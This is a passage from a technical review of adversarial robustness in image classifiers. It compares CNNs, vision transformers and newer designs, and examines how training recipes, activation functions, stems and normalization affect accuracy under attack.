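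Even with the best optimizer, schedule and augmentation found in a search, ResNet-50 classified only 6.3% of ImageNet-A correctly, against 12.2% for DeiT-S. On Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 10.8% and DeiT-S 13.0%. DeiT-S also made fewer errors on ImageNet-C. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S did not help much, as it scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A. A DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 still scored 10.9%.

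Bai and colleagues conclude that the transformer's attention-like design is responsible. This is plausible, but their search left out GELU, the change that had mattered most in adversarial training. ImageNet-A also favours transformers somewhat because, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out, its creators selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. That objection doesn't apply to the other two test sets.

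*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) also compares the designs under identical training recipes and suggests that self-attention accounts for the transformers' advantage. But its results show ConvNeXt, the modernized CNN, ahead of Swin. Some transformers handle natural shift better than some CNNs, but we can infer little from this about how well they resist an attacker. The ordinarily trained DeiT-S that did so well on these test sets classified nothing correctly when attacked at 4/255.

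### Recipes made for adversarial training

If training settings can change a transformer's score by eight points, the tie that Bai and colleagues found might only reflect how well people knew how to train each design in 2021. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) looked for settings that suit transformers and found two that were almost essential on small datasets. The first was starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which raised robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. The second was gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training update. Clipping raised a standard ViT's score on CIFAR-10 from 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, to 48.3%, but it made almost no difference to CNNs.

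Mo and colleagues then compared transformers trained in this way with CNNs that kept their default recipe, and the ranking depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 led a small Swin 49.0% to 44.0% under AutoAttack. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, Swin led 71.8% to 61.0%. On the full ImageNet, a larger Swin and a WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) were nearly level at 38.6% and 38.1%. Mo and colleagues suggest that Swin's design suits high-resolution images. Since only the transformers had a specially tuned recipe, Swin's lead on Imagenette may partly reflect that tuning.

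Comparing architectures under a single training recipe can be misleading. ConViT-B is a transformer with attention layers that start out behaving like convolutions. With the new recipe it scored 34.2% on CIFAR-10, 15 points below a standard ViT. Mo and colleagues then weakened the attack early in training by blocking some of the gradients that pass through attention and leaving some patches unperturbed. ConViT-B rose to 49.3% and the standard ViT to 50.0%, so nearly all of the apparent difference between the two architectures came from the first few passes of training.

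In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) instead used only basic augmentation, such as cropping and flipping. Transformers usually need strong augmentation in ordinary training, but adversarial perturbations already make the training images hard. Debenedetti and colleagues also raised the attack limit gradually over the first ten passes through the training data and increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tenfold.

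For XCiT-S12, a more recent kind of transformer, gradually raising the attack limit added 0.7 points on ImageNet, lighter augmentation added 9.4, and stronger weight decay added 3.0. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for three networks of similar size.

| Network | Design | Weights | Usual recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | transformer | 22 million | 32.7% | 37.9% |
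| XCiT-S12 | transformer | 26 million | 28.7% | 41.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 29 million | 0.1% (training failed) | 44.4% |

DeiT-S now scored higher than either network had in Bai and colleagues' experiments, but ConvNeXt-T, a modern CNN, beat both DeiT-S and XCiT-S12. Singh and colleagues later found that a ConvNeXt also beat a ViT of similar size when they trained both from scratch. Debenedetti and colleagues write that switching to vision transformers can bring a "drastic boost" in robustness, and XCiT-S12 did beat the GELU version of ResNet-50 by six points, but ResNet-50 is a much older design.

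ConvNeXt's designers borrowed several features from transformers, including GELU, a different normalization layer and a patch-based stem, so its lead can't be attributed to convolution alone. The labels "CNN" and "transformer" no longer separate the components that might affect robustness.

The training recipes conflict. Mo and colleagues got their best results with SGD, which Bai and colleagues had considered unsuitable for transformers. Mo and colleagues also found that CutMix helped, while Debenedetti and colleagues did better without it. Those two studies used different datasets and starting weights, so each finding may be right for its own setting. These conflicts make it hard to know when a design has been trained with the recipe that suits it best.

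### The highest published scores

For years, WideResNets held the robustness records on CIFAR-10. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues argued in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that ViTs had fallen behind because they overfit small datasets. They adversarially trained ViTs on a mix of real images and synthetic ones from a pool of 50 million. The leading WideResNets had also been trained with synthetic images.

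After 2,000 training passes, Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2 reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 70.7% for a WideResNet with about three times as many weights. They checked whether their new optimizer, Lion, explained the result. Lion improved a smaller WideResNet by only 0.1 points, but the ViT could not train properly with SGD.

The lead is too small to show that attention is better. Wu and colleagues had tuned the balance between clean and robust accuracy in the training loss to suit the ViT. With the balance that suits WideResNets, the ViT scored between 70.5% and 71.1%, depending on another setting. More impressively, the ViT matched the WideResNet with far fewer weights and a little over half the computation per image.

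A larger model, ViT-L/2, scored 72.2% after 2,000 passes and 75.0% after 10,000. The previous record, set by a WideResNet with 2,000 passes, was 71.1%, so most of the improvement came from longer training. According to Wu and colleagues, transformers also led the ImageNet ranking on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models.

These were the leading results in early 2025, and newer models may have passed them by late 2026. Records are a poor way to rank designs, because the top models differ in size, data and length of training. These results do show that transformers can reach the highest levels of robustness on small images as well as large ones, which seemed doubtful in 2022. But even the 75.0% model still misclassifies a quarter of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker may change each pixel value by about 3%.

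### Newer designs

Vision state space models process image patches in sequence and update a compact summary as they go, instead of using attention to relate every patch to every other. If they beat CNNs after ordinary training, under very small perturbations, that would be weak evidence of greater robustness, because DeiT-S, a ViT, had such a lead and lost it completely at 4/255. A useful comparison would train each design adversarially, with settings tuned for it, and include a modern CNN such as ConvNeXt as well as ResNet-50.

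Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) change the activation function, the component that made the difference for ResNet-50. Instead of one fixed curve such as ReLU or GELU, a KAN learns a separate curve for each connection. In *KAN-Robust-Bench*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) tested three KAN image classifiers on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, their accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255 was 2.4% to 7.6%. Adversarial training raised this to between 38.0% and 54.6%. Learned curves therefore gave little protection by themselves, and training again had a much larger effect.

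The best of the three, PoolKANNeXt, combines KAN layers with a layout based on ConvNeXt. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 54.7%, close to the 53.8% that Mo and colleagues reported for their best standard ViT under an attack with the same limit and step size. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks differently. Meymani and Razavi-Far did not test a CNN or transformer themselves. They also trained the three KANs for different numbers of passes, from 30 to 200, so their ranking of the KANs may partly reflect differences in training.

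They also did not use AutoAttack, though one of their results suggests it would have been worthwhile. After adversarial training, a network called KANICE kept 56.2% accuracy against a single-step attack with a limit of 0.09, but only 38.0% against PGD with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. Any perturbation within the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so the single-step attack clearly missed many errors. PGD may have missed some as well, and AutoAttack's gradient-free search could help find them.

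Meymani and Razavi-Far review earlier comparisons of KANs with conventional networks, and the results conflict. Alter and colleagues (2024) found convolutional KANs generally more robust than CNNs of similar size, while Ostanin and colleagues (2024) found that a KAN lost more accuracy under attack than a conventional network on handwritten digits. Djosic and colleagues (2024) tested five networks and found the conventional one the most robust against a single-step attack but among the least robust against PGD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had seen a similar reversal between ResNets and ViTs, so a ranking based on one attack is weak evidence in comparisons of KANs too.

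## Which design details change robustness when training is held fixed?

Several parts of ConvNeXt could explain its advantage over ResNet-50. To find out which matter, researchers change one part at a time and train every version with the same recipe. The stem and the activation function have large effects, but the size of each effect depends on the rest of the network.

### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt in steps

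Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, converted ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt step by step. They trained each version normally on ImageNet, then adversarially for 16 epochs with a single-step ℓ∞ attack. They tested on 1,000 images with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, limiting perturbations to 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ2. Training included no ℓ2 attacks.

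| Version | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ robust accuracy | ℓ2 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| with GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| with patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| with depth-wise filters | 63.0% | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| with GELU and patch stem | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| with all three changes | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| complete ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | 29.5% |

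(A depth-wise filter reads only one of a layer's parallel grids of features, called channels, instead of all of them. Croce and Hein widened the network to make up for the lost weights.)

In a ResNet-50, replacing ReLU with GELU adds 1.5 points of ℓ∞ robustness, and replacing the original stem with a patch stem removes 0.7. If these effects simply added up, a network with both changes would score 28.9%, but it scores 33.4%, because GELU adds 6.0 points in a network with a patch stem. Testing the patch stem only in a ReLU network, and only against ℓ∞ attacks, would therefore have suggested that it reduces robustness.

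The nine points that Bai and colleagues gained from GELU therefore hold only for their network and their much longer training recipe.

Some of the differences could also be noise. With 1,000 test images, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and Croce and Hein report no repeated training runs. The two single-component effects are too small to trust. The joint gain is more convincing because a similar one appeared after 100 passes of training, when ResNet-50 with GELU scored 36.7%, the version with all three changes 44.0%, and ConvNeXt-T 46.2%. The modified ResNet may have had a slight advantage, since it needed up to three attack steps in training to avoid a collapse, while the other two networks used at most two.

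The later steps towards ConvNeXt had mixed effects. Using blocks that widen in the middle instead of narrowing lowered robustness by 2.2 points under ℓ∞ and 10.4 under ℓ2. Layer Scale, a learned multiplier on each block's output, raised robustness by 1.4 points under ℓ∞ but reduced it by 7.2 under ℓ2. Together, the later steps shifted vulnerability from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 attacks, leaving the complete ConvNeXt 2.9 points better under ℓ∞ and 8.7 points worse under ℓ2 than the ResNet with all three early changes.

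### Why smooth activations help

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, trace the benefit of functions like GELU to the quality of gradients. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to construct the attack and then to update the weights. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in the input can switch a unit's gradient on or off. One smooth substitute is parametric softplus:

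$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right) \qquad\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

Xie and colleagues set α to 10 in softplus. When a unit's input moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope rises only from 0.475 to 0.525, so a gradient computed at one point is still a good approximation nearby.

To test the explanation, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ReLU in the network but used the slope of softplus to compute gradients. Robust accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack was 33.0% with ordinary gradients. It rose to 34.5% when only the training attack used smooth gradients, to 35.8% when only the weight updates did, and to 36.9% when both did. Putting softplus into the network as well raised it to 38.7%.

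All but the last of these networks are ordinary ReLU networks once training ends, so about two-thirds of the benefit of softplus (3.9 of 5.7 points) came from better training. The rest required a different finished network. This partly explains why Bai and colleagues could describe GELU as part of a training recipe. More computation was a poor substitute for smooth gradients. Doubling the number of attack steps in training added 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered robustness by 1.8 points.

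Two further tests support smoothness as the cause. Smooth functions also tend to give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, where ReLU outputs zero, so Xie and colleagues built a smooth function that is zero there too. It still scored 40.3%. They also gave ELU, which is smooth at only one setting of its parameter, an increasingly sharp corner. Its score fell from 41.1% to 33.2%, while a variant that stays smooth at every setting lost at most 0.5 points.

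Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains. ReLU's rough gradients hinder attacks, so tests should overestimate the robustness of ReLU networks.

The best result on ImageNet was 42.3%, with a function called SiLU (also known as Swish). On CIFAR-10, however, SiLU did worse than ReLU, and GELU's advantage over ReLU was only 0.7 points. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that what matters is how sharply the function bends. They used a family of functions that includes SiLU:

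$$\sigma(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}} \qquad\qquad \max|\sigma''|=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

SiLU has α = 1 and a maximum curvature of 0.5. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α set to each whole number from 1 to 50, for this formula and two related ones. Under AutoAttack, robustness peaked at curvatures between 4 and 10. The best version of the formula above had a curvature of 7 and scored 54.8%, compared with 51.7% for GELU, 51.4% for ReLU and 48.1% for SiLU.

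They ran each setting only once, and choosing the best of many single runs tends to exaggerate its advantage. But all three formulas scored between 54.5% and 54.8% at a curvature of 7, so the gain of about three points is probably real. The preferred range may not apply beyond CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the only datasets they used. In Xie and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, SiLU beat softplus by 3.6 points, even though softplus's curvature of 2.5 was closer to that range. Properties other than curvature matter on CIFAR-10 too, since ELU has a higher curvature than SiLU but scored five points lower.

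Yu and colleagues propose a mechanism in which moderate curvature leads training to flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights change the loss less. But they measured this flatness in networks with ordinary training, so they have not shown that it explains the results of adversarial training.

### Two stems in three architectures

Singh and colleagues tested the stem more widely. They compared ConvNeXt, the plain ViT, and the hybrid isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps the ViT's constant grid of tokens but replaces attention with depth-wise filters. Each network had either a patch stem or a convolutional stem, and they improved the training recipe in three stages. Each cell in the table gives ℓ∞ robust accuracy, then ℓ2 robust accuracy, both under AutoAttack.

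| Network and stem | From scratch, 50 passes | + pretrained weights | + heavy augmentation | + 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch | 37.1 / 28.9 | 41.6 / 42.4 | 46.5 / 38.1 | 48.6 / 38.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | 37.6 / 40.2 | 42.2 / 42.4 | 47.5 / 47.8 | 49.5 / 48.4 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, patch | 31.7 / 20.8 | 38.9 / 38.3 | 38.5 / 36.5 | 44.2 / 36.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional | 33.5 / 40.0 | 41.8 / 46.2 | 42.1 / 47.2 | 45.9 / 49.2 |
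| ViT-S, patch | 31.8 / 35.5 | 39.1 / 34.5 | 39.2 / 37.3 | 44.0 / 37.5 |
| ViT-S, convolutional | 34.4 / 39.2 | 44.3 / 47.1 | 44.0 / 47.1 | 48.1 / 50.4 |

For the ViT with a patch stem, the better recipe raises ℓ∞ robustness by 12.2 points, from 31.8% to 44.0%. Pretrained weights add 7.3 points and longer training adds 4.8. Changing the stem while keeping the recipe fixed adds 2.6 points when training from scratch and between 4.1 and 5.2 at the later stages. Together, the new recipe and stem add 16.3 points, and the recipe contributes at least three times as much as the stem.

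From the second stage onward, the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the networks with convolutional stems had additional standard training. A separate test suggests the extra training did not cause the difference. Singh and colleagues attached an untrained convolutional stem to a pretrained ViT-S and went straight to adversarial training with heavy augmentation. This network scored 43.3%, compared with 39.2% for the patch stem, though the convolutional stem uses 8% more computation.

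In the same experiments, replacing attention with convolution made almost no difference when the models used patch stems. With those stems, the ViT and isotropic ConvNeXt have about 22 million weights each and differ by at most 0.7 points of ℓ∞ robustness at every stage. With convolutional stems, the ViT leads by 0.9 to 2.5 points, so attention may benefit more from that stem. The overall layout matters more than the choice between attention and convolution. Ordinary ConvNeXt, which starts from 4-pixel patches and gradually shrinks its grid, beats the isotropic version by 2.7 to 8.0 points with patch stems. It also has about 28% more weights, although the two need similar amounts of computation.

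For ConvNeXt, the convolutional stem adds at most one point under ℓ∞, which is hard to distinguish from noise on 5,000 test images without repeated runs. Under ℓ2 it adds about ten points at three of the four stages.

### Do patch stems help or hurt?

Croce and Hein raised ResNet-50's ℓ2 robust accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4% by replacing its convolutional stem with a patch stem. A year later, with Singh, they raised ConvNeXt's from 28.9% to 40.2% by replacing its patch stem with a convolutional one. These results are compatible because the two convolutional stems differ.

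| Stem | Layers | Grid from a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50's original | 7×7 filters moving 2 pixels at a time, then max pooling | 56×56 |
| ConvNeXt's patch stem | separate 4×4 patches | 56×56 |
| ConvNeXt's convolutional stem | two layers of 3×3 filters, each moving 2 positions at a time | 56×56 |
| ViT's patch stem | separate 16×16 patches | 14×14 |
| ViT's convolutional stem | four layers of 3×3 filters, each moving 2 positions at a time | 14×14 |

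ResNet-50's stem combines large filters with max pooling, an abrupt selection step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The convolutional stems of Singh and colleagues use small filters, normalization and GELU.

Singh and colleagues also tried intermediate designs on ConvNeXt. With 7×7 filters in the first layer, the size ResNet-50 uses, and 3×3 in the second, ℓ2 robust accuracy was 38.8%, about the same as the patch stem's 38.1%. Shrinking the first-layer filters to 5×5 raised it to 44.2%, and shrinking them to 3×3 raised it to 47.8%. The difference between 5×5 and 3×3 disappeared when both versions were first given full ordinary training, so it is uncertain whether 3×3 filters are better.

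Filter size doesn't fully explain ResNet-50's large gain, because in ConvNeXt the 7×7 stem did as well as the patch stem. Max pooling is a plausible cause of the rest. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced only ResNet-50's max pooling, moving its downsampling into the next block. Accuracy under a 10-step ℓ∞ PGD attack rose from 30.6% to 33.1%, while a patch stem reached 31.7%. Increasing the overlap between patches raised accuracy steadily, to 33.2% at a stride of one pixel. Peng and colleagues did not test ℓ2 attacks, so the role of max pooling there is still a guess.

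Croce and Hein had offered another explanation. They suggested that a patch stem reduces the number of input dimensions by processing separate groups of pixels. For *d* dimensions,

$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

so when *d* is smaller, the two kinds of limit are more alike, and training against one should help more against the other. The later results count against the idea that separate patches are essential, since overlapping 3×3 filters did better. Singh and colleagues describe the reason for the convolutional stem's benefit as an open question.

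Small filters are not best in every network. In a ViT, a stem with two layers of 7×7 filters matched the 3×3 stem under ℓ2 and beat it under ℓ1, 32.3% to 27.0%, but scored three points lower under ℓ∞. In InternImage, a recent CNN that already has a convolutional stem, replacing that stem with a patch stem left ℓ∞ robustness unchanged and lowered ℓ2 robustness by only 1.3 points.

### Design rules and stronger baselines

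Peng and colleagues combined four changes into a set of rules for robust CNNs. They redistributed depth and width, used a wider stem without max pooling, replaced ReLU with SiLU, and added squeeze-and-excitation blocks. These blocks average each channel over the whole image and use the averages to scale the channels.

Adding the changes one after another to ResNet-50 on ImageNet raised accuracy under the 10-step attack from 30.6% to 39.7%. The changes to depth and width added 3.3 points, the stem 1.0, squeeze-and-excitation 1.5 and SiLU 3.2. Peng and colleagues trained each version three times and tested each trained network three times. The standard deviations were at most 0.3 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gains.

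The gains from these changes partly overlap. On an otherwise unmodified ResNet-50, replacing max pooling added 2.5 points and widening the stem added 1.5. After the change in depth and width, the two together added only 1.0. In Croce and Hein's experiments, however, GELU and the patch stem strengthened each other's effect, so we can't predict from single tests whether combined components will add more or less than the sum of their separate gains.

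ConvNeXt has one activation per block where ResNet-50 has three, and this seems to hurt robustness. When Peng and colleagues removed two of the three activations in each ResNet-50 block, accuracy under attack fell to 24.8% on average. Croce and Hein also saw a 1.8-point loss when they removed activation and normalization layers together.

The gain from the complete set of rules depends heavily on the baseline. These are AutoAttack results, at 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

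| Dataset and network | Training | Original | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | standard adversarial training | 35.0% | 44.1% | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | standard adversarial training | 50.2% | 52.1% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | with 1 million synthetic images | 65.0% | 66.3% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | with 50 million synthetic images | 70.7% | 71.1% | 0.4 |

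The strongest training recipe added about 20 points to the WideResNet without any redesign. With that recipe, the new design added 0.38 points, or 38 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and Peng and colleagues report no repeated runs for this result. Wu and colleagues took the small gain as a sign that further changes to WideResNets would achieve little. That may be too pessimistic, since a smaller WideResNet trained with one million synthetic images gained 3.5 points from the same design rules. But gains over a weakly trained baseline overstate what a design will add to the best available training.

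### A fixed recipe can favour one design

Two architectures can swap rank depending on which training recipe is held fixed. Croce and Hein used AdamW, an optimizer common for transformers, and ConvNeXt-T beat ResNet-50 by 37.9% to 28.1%. When Peng and colleagues trained both with a fast recipe that suits ResNets, ResNet-50 scored 30.4% and ConvNeXt-T only 10.5%. The two studies used different attacks, but both set an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and a difference in attack strength could hardly reverse a gap this large. Peng and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt's failure to the optimizer, learning rate and augmentation.

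A single training setting can affect robustness more than any of these components. When Singh and colleagues increased weight decay tenfold, ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem fell from 47.5% to 27.5%, while the corresponding ViT fell from 44.0% to 37.2%. Debenedetti and colleagues, however, had gained three points on another transformer by increasing weight decay. The benefit of smooth activations may also depend on weight decay. According to Peng and colleagues, an earlier group found them no better than ReLU unless normalization-layer weights were exempt from decay.

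*NERO-Net* (2026), which describes an automated search for robust CNNs, objects to all ablations on adversarially trained networks because they make it hard to isolate the architecture's contribution. The experiment with ReLU networks and smooth gradients supports this objection, since much of the apparent design effect came from easier training. But networks without adversarial training are also hard to compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all such networks to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little room for one design to do better than another.

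## Does normalization make networks vulnerable?

ConvNeXt also replaces ResNet-50's batch normalization with layer normalization. Several researchers blame batch normalization for adversarial vulnerability, and in ordinary training it does make image classifiers easier to fool. Limited evidence suggests that this effect disappears when networks train only on attacked images.

### How normalization can enlarge a small change

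A batch normalization layer rescales each unit's output by comparing it with the same unit's outputs for other images in the training batch. For image *i*, it turns the value $h_i$ into

$$\tilde h_i=\gamma\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the unit's values across the batch, and *c* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the offset β.

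After training, the layer uses stored averages of μ and σ², so it multiplies any change in its input by about γ/σ. If a unit's values typically vary by 0.1 and γ is 1, a change of 0.01 becomes 0.1. A faint pattern can therefore reach the next layer on the same scale as a strong one. This amplification doesn't necessarily make the network easier to fool, because training can also shrink γ or the weights that follow.

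Transformers usually use layer normalization, which takes the mean and variance over the *d* features of a single token, or RMSNorm, which skips the mean:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

(The symbol ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature.) Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

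*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs of LayerNorm and RMSNorm lie on an ellipsoid, so no input can make them arbitrarily large. The outputs can still be very sensitive to small changes in the input. With two features and γ = 1, RMSNorm turns (0.01, 0.01) into (1, 1). Lowering the second input value by 0.02 changes the output to (1, −1). The same change to an input of (1, 1) gives about (1.01, 0.99).

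### The case against batch normalization

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinarily trained CNNs with and without batch normalization. It mainly used VGG, a family of CNNs developed independently of batch normalization, so that removing the normalization would not disrupt the design. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) extended the comparison to other networks and other kinds of normalization. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy without and then with batch normalization, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

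| Dataset and network | Study | Clean accuracy | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), VGG8 | Galloway and colleagues | 92.6 / 94.5 | ℓ∞ | 27.1 / 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | Galloway and colleagues | 87.9 / 88.7 | ℓ∞ | 52.9 / 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Benz and colleagues | 92.2 / 95.6 | ℓ2 | 29.2 / 9.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Benz and colleagues | 71.6 / 76.5 | ℓ2 | 28.0 / 19.5 |

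Batch normalization raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy in every case. Tuning doesn't easily explain the loss of robust accuracy. When Galloway and colleagues trained VGG8 for longer on CIFAR-10 and gave the normalized version a higher learning rate, its robust accuracy was still 15 points below that of the unnormalized version.

But these perturbations were small. The ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 was about 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. On ImageNet, an ℓ∞ limit of just 1/255 left ResNet-50 with 2.2% accuracy without batch normalization and 0.5% with it. Normalization affects how large a perturbation it takes to make an ordinarily trained network fail, but the network is far from robust to standard attacks with or without it.

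Gradient masking could produce the same gap by making the unnormalized networks look more robust than they are. Galloway and colleagues tried to rule this out by transferring adversarial images between networks, but their results are mixed. Images made on an unnormalized VGG-11 did 5 or 6 points more damage to deeper unnormalized networks than to normalized ones, while images made on a normalized VGG-11 did 6 to 13 points more damage to the normalized networks. Attacks seem to transfer best between networks of the same kind, so this is a poor test of which kind is more robust.

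The measured effect of normalization also depends on the attack. Benz and colleagues found that batch normalization raised VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.3% to 51.3% under a single-step attack with a limit of 4/255. They explain that gradients change direction more quickly in normalized networks, so one large step misses errors that many small steps would find.

### Why normalized networks learn fragile features

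Benz and colleagues argue that normalization helps networks learn the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. They trained ResNet-18 on images whose labels matched only invisible perturbations. The network began to learn after about 25 passes through the data with batch normalization, but never did better than guessing without it.

A further experiment used a dataset in which robust features pointed to one class and fragile features to another. The normalized network first followed the robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with them, but later switched to the fragile ones. The unnormalized network followed the robust features throughout. This is good evidence that batch normalization changes what a network learns, as well as how strongly it amplifies its inputs.

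*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) focuses instead on how adversarial images shift the distribution behind batch normalization's statistics. That shift can't fully explain the vulnerability, because layer, group and instance normalization also lowered robustness in most of Benz and colleagues' tests, and they compute their statistics from each image separately. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's accuracy on adversarial images fell from 29.2% without normalization to 7.2% with layer normalization, 6.4% with group normalization and 10.8% with instance normalization.

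*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compared matched networks under random noise and structured changes such as shifted rows of pixels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the networks with batch normalization often stayed accurate at low noise levels, then failed more abruptly as the noise grew. These changes were not attacks, so the result supports the claim about sensitivity but doesn't measure adversarial robustness.

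### The effect depends on the recipe

Weight decay can affect adversarial vulnerability more than batch normalization does. Galloway and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels and attacked it with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1.

| Weight decay | Without batch normalization | With batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 8.6% |
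| Strong | 87.9% | 66.2% |

The normalized network with strong weight decay was more robust than the unnormalized network without weight decay. Batch normalization's inventors had suggested that developers could reduce other forms of regularization when using it. Developers who follow that advice by reducing weight decay may lose robustness from both the normalization and the weaker weight decay.

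These experiments also qualify Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that vulnerability grows with the number of input values. Galloway and colleagues point out that batch normalization confounded that work. With strong weight decay and no batch normalization, their network scored 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels a side.

Batch normalization had no visible effect on robustness when Benz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 only on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. They reason that normalization makes fragile features easier to learn, but that this doesn't matter when adversarial training discards those features. This is the most important result for judging whether batch normalization causes vulnerability, but it comes from one small network and a 10-step attack on 1,000 images.

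### Mixing clean and attacked images

Training only on attacked images lowers accuracy on clean ones, so many developers mix in clean images. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) found that this mixing can greatly reduce robustness. Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/255 and tested it with a 2,000-step attack that aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. Accuracy under attack was 39.2% after training only on attacked images, but 20.9% after training on an equal mix of attacked and clean images.

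Xie and Yuille blamed the batch statistics. Suppose a unit has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, but mean 1 and variance 4 on attacked ones. On an equal mix of the two, it has mean 0.5 and variance 2.75, which match neither group.

To fix this, they gave clean and attacked images separate batch normalization layers while sharing all other weights, a design from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). Using the layers for attacked images, the network scored 38.3%. Replacing batch normalization with group normalization, which normalizes each image separately, gave 39.0%.

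Separate layers create a practical problem at test time, when choosing between them requires knowing whether an image has been attacked. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids this problem by using separate layers only in training, then classifying every image with the set trained on attacked images.

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) showed that separate statistics are unnecessary. A ResNet-50 with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets (γ and β) was as robust as one with fully separate normalization layers. Networks with shared layer or group normalization lost almost all their robustness, even though neither method mixes statistics across images. Xie and Yuille had reported a conflicting result for group normalization, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute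 to the stronger attack in their 2022 paper, which counted any wrong class as a success.

A vision transformer failed the same way when it shared all its weights between clean and attacked images. Rebuffi and colleagues fixed this by giving each kind of image its own classification token, an extra learned input to the transformer. This added 768 weights to a network of 86 million. Robust accuracy reached 49.9% with the token for attacked images.

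Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two possible causes in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained all these networks on a mix of clean and attacked images, and the scores are for AutoAttack.

| Batch normalization | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Everything separate | 46.2% | 23.1% |
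| Only scales and offsets separate | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Only statistics separate | 43.0% | 10.6% |
| Everything shared, with an extra loss term | not reported | 23.6% |

At the smaller limit, separating either the statistics or the scales and offsets works. At the larger limit, separate scales and offsets recover all the lost robustness, while separate statistics recover less than half. Zhang and colleagues also found that clean and attacked images produce nearly the same statistics when they pass through the same scales and offsets. Most of the difference Xie and Yuille measured therefore came from what the separate layers had learned.

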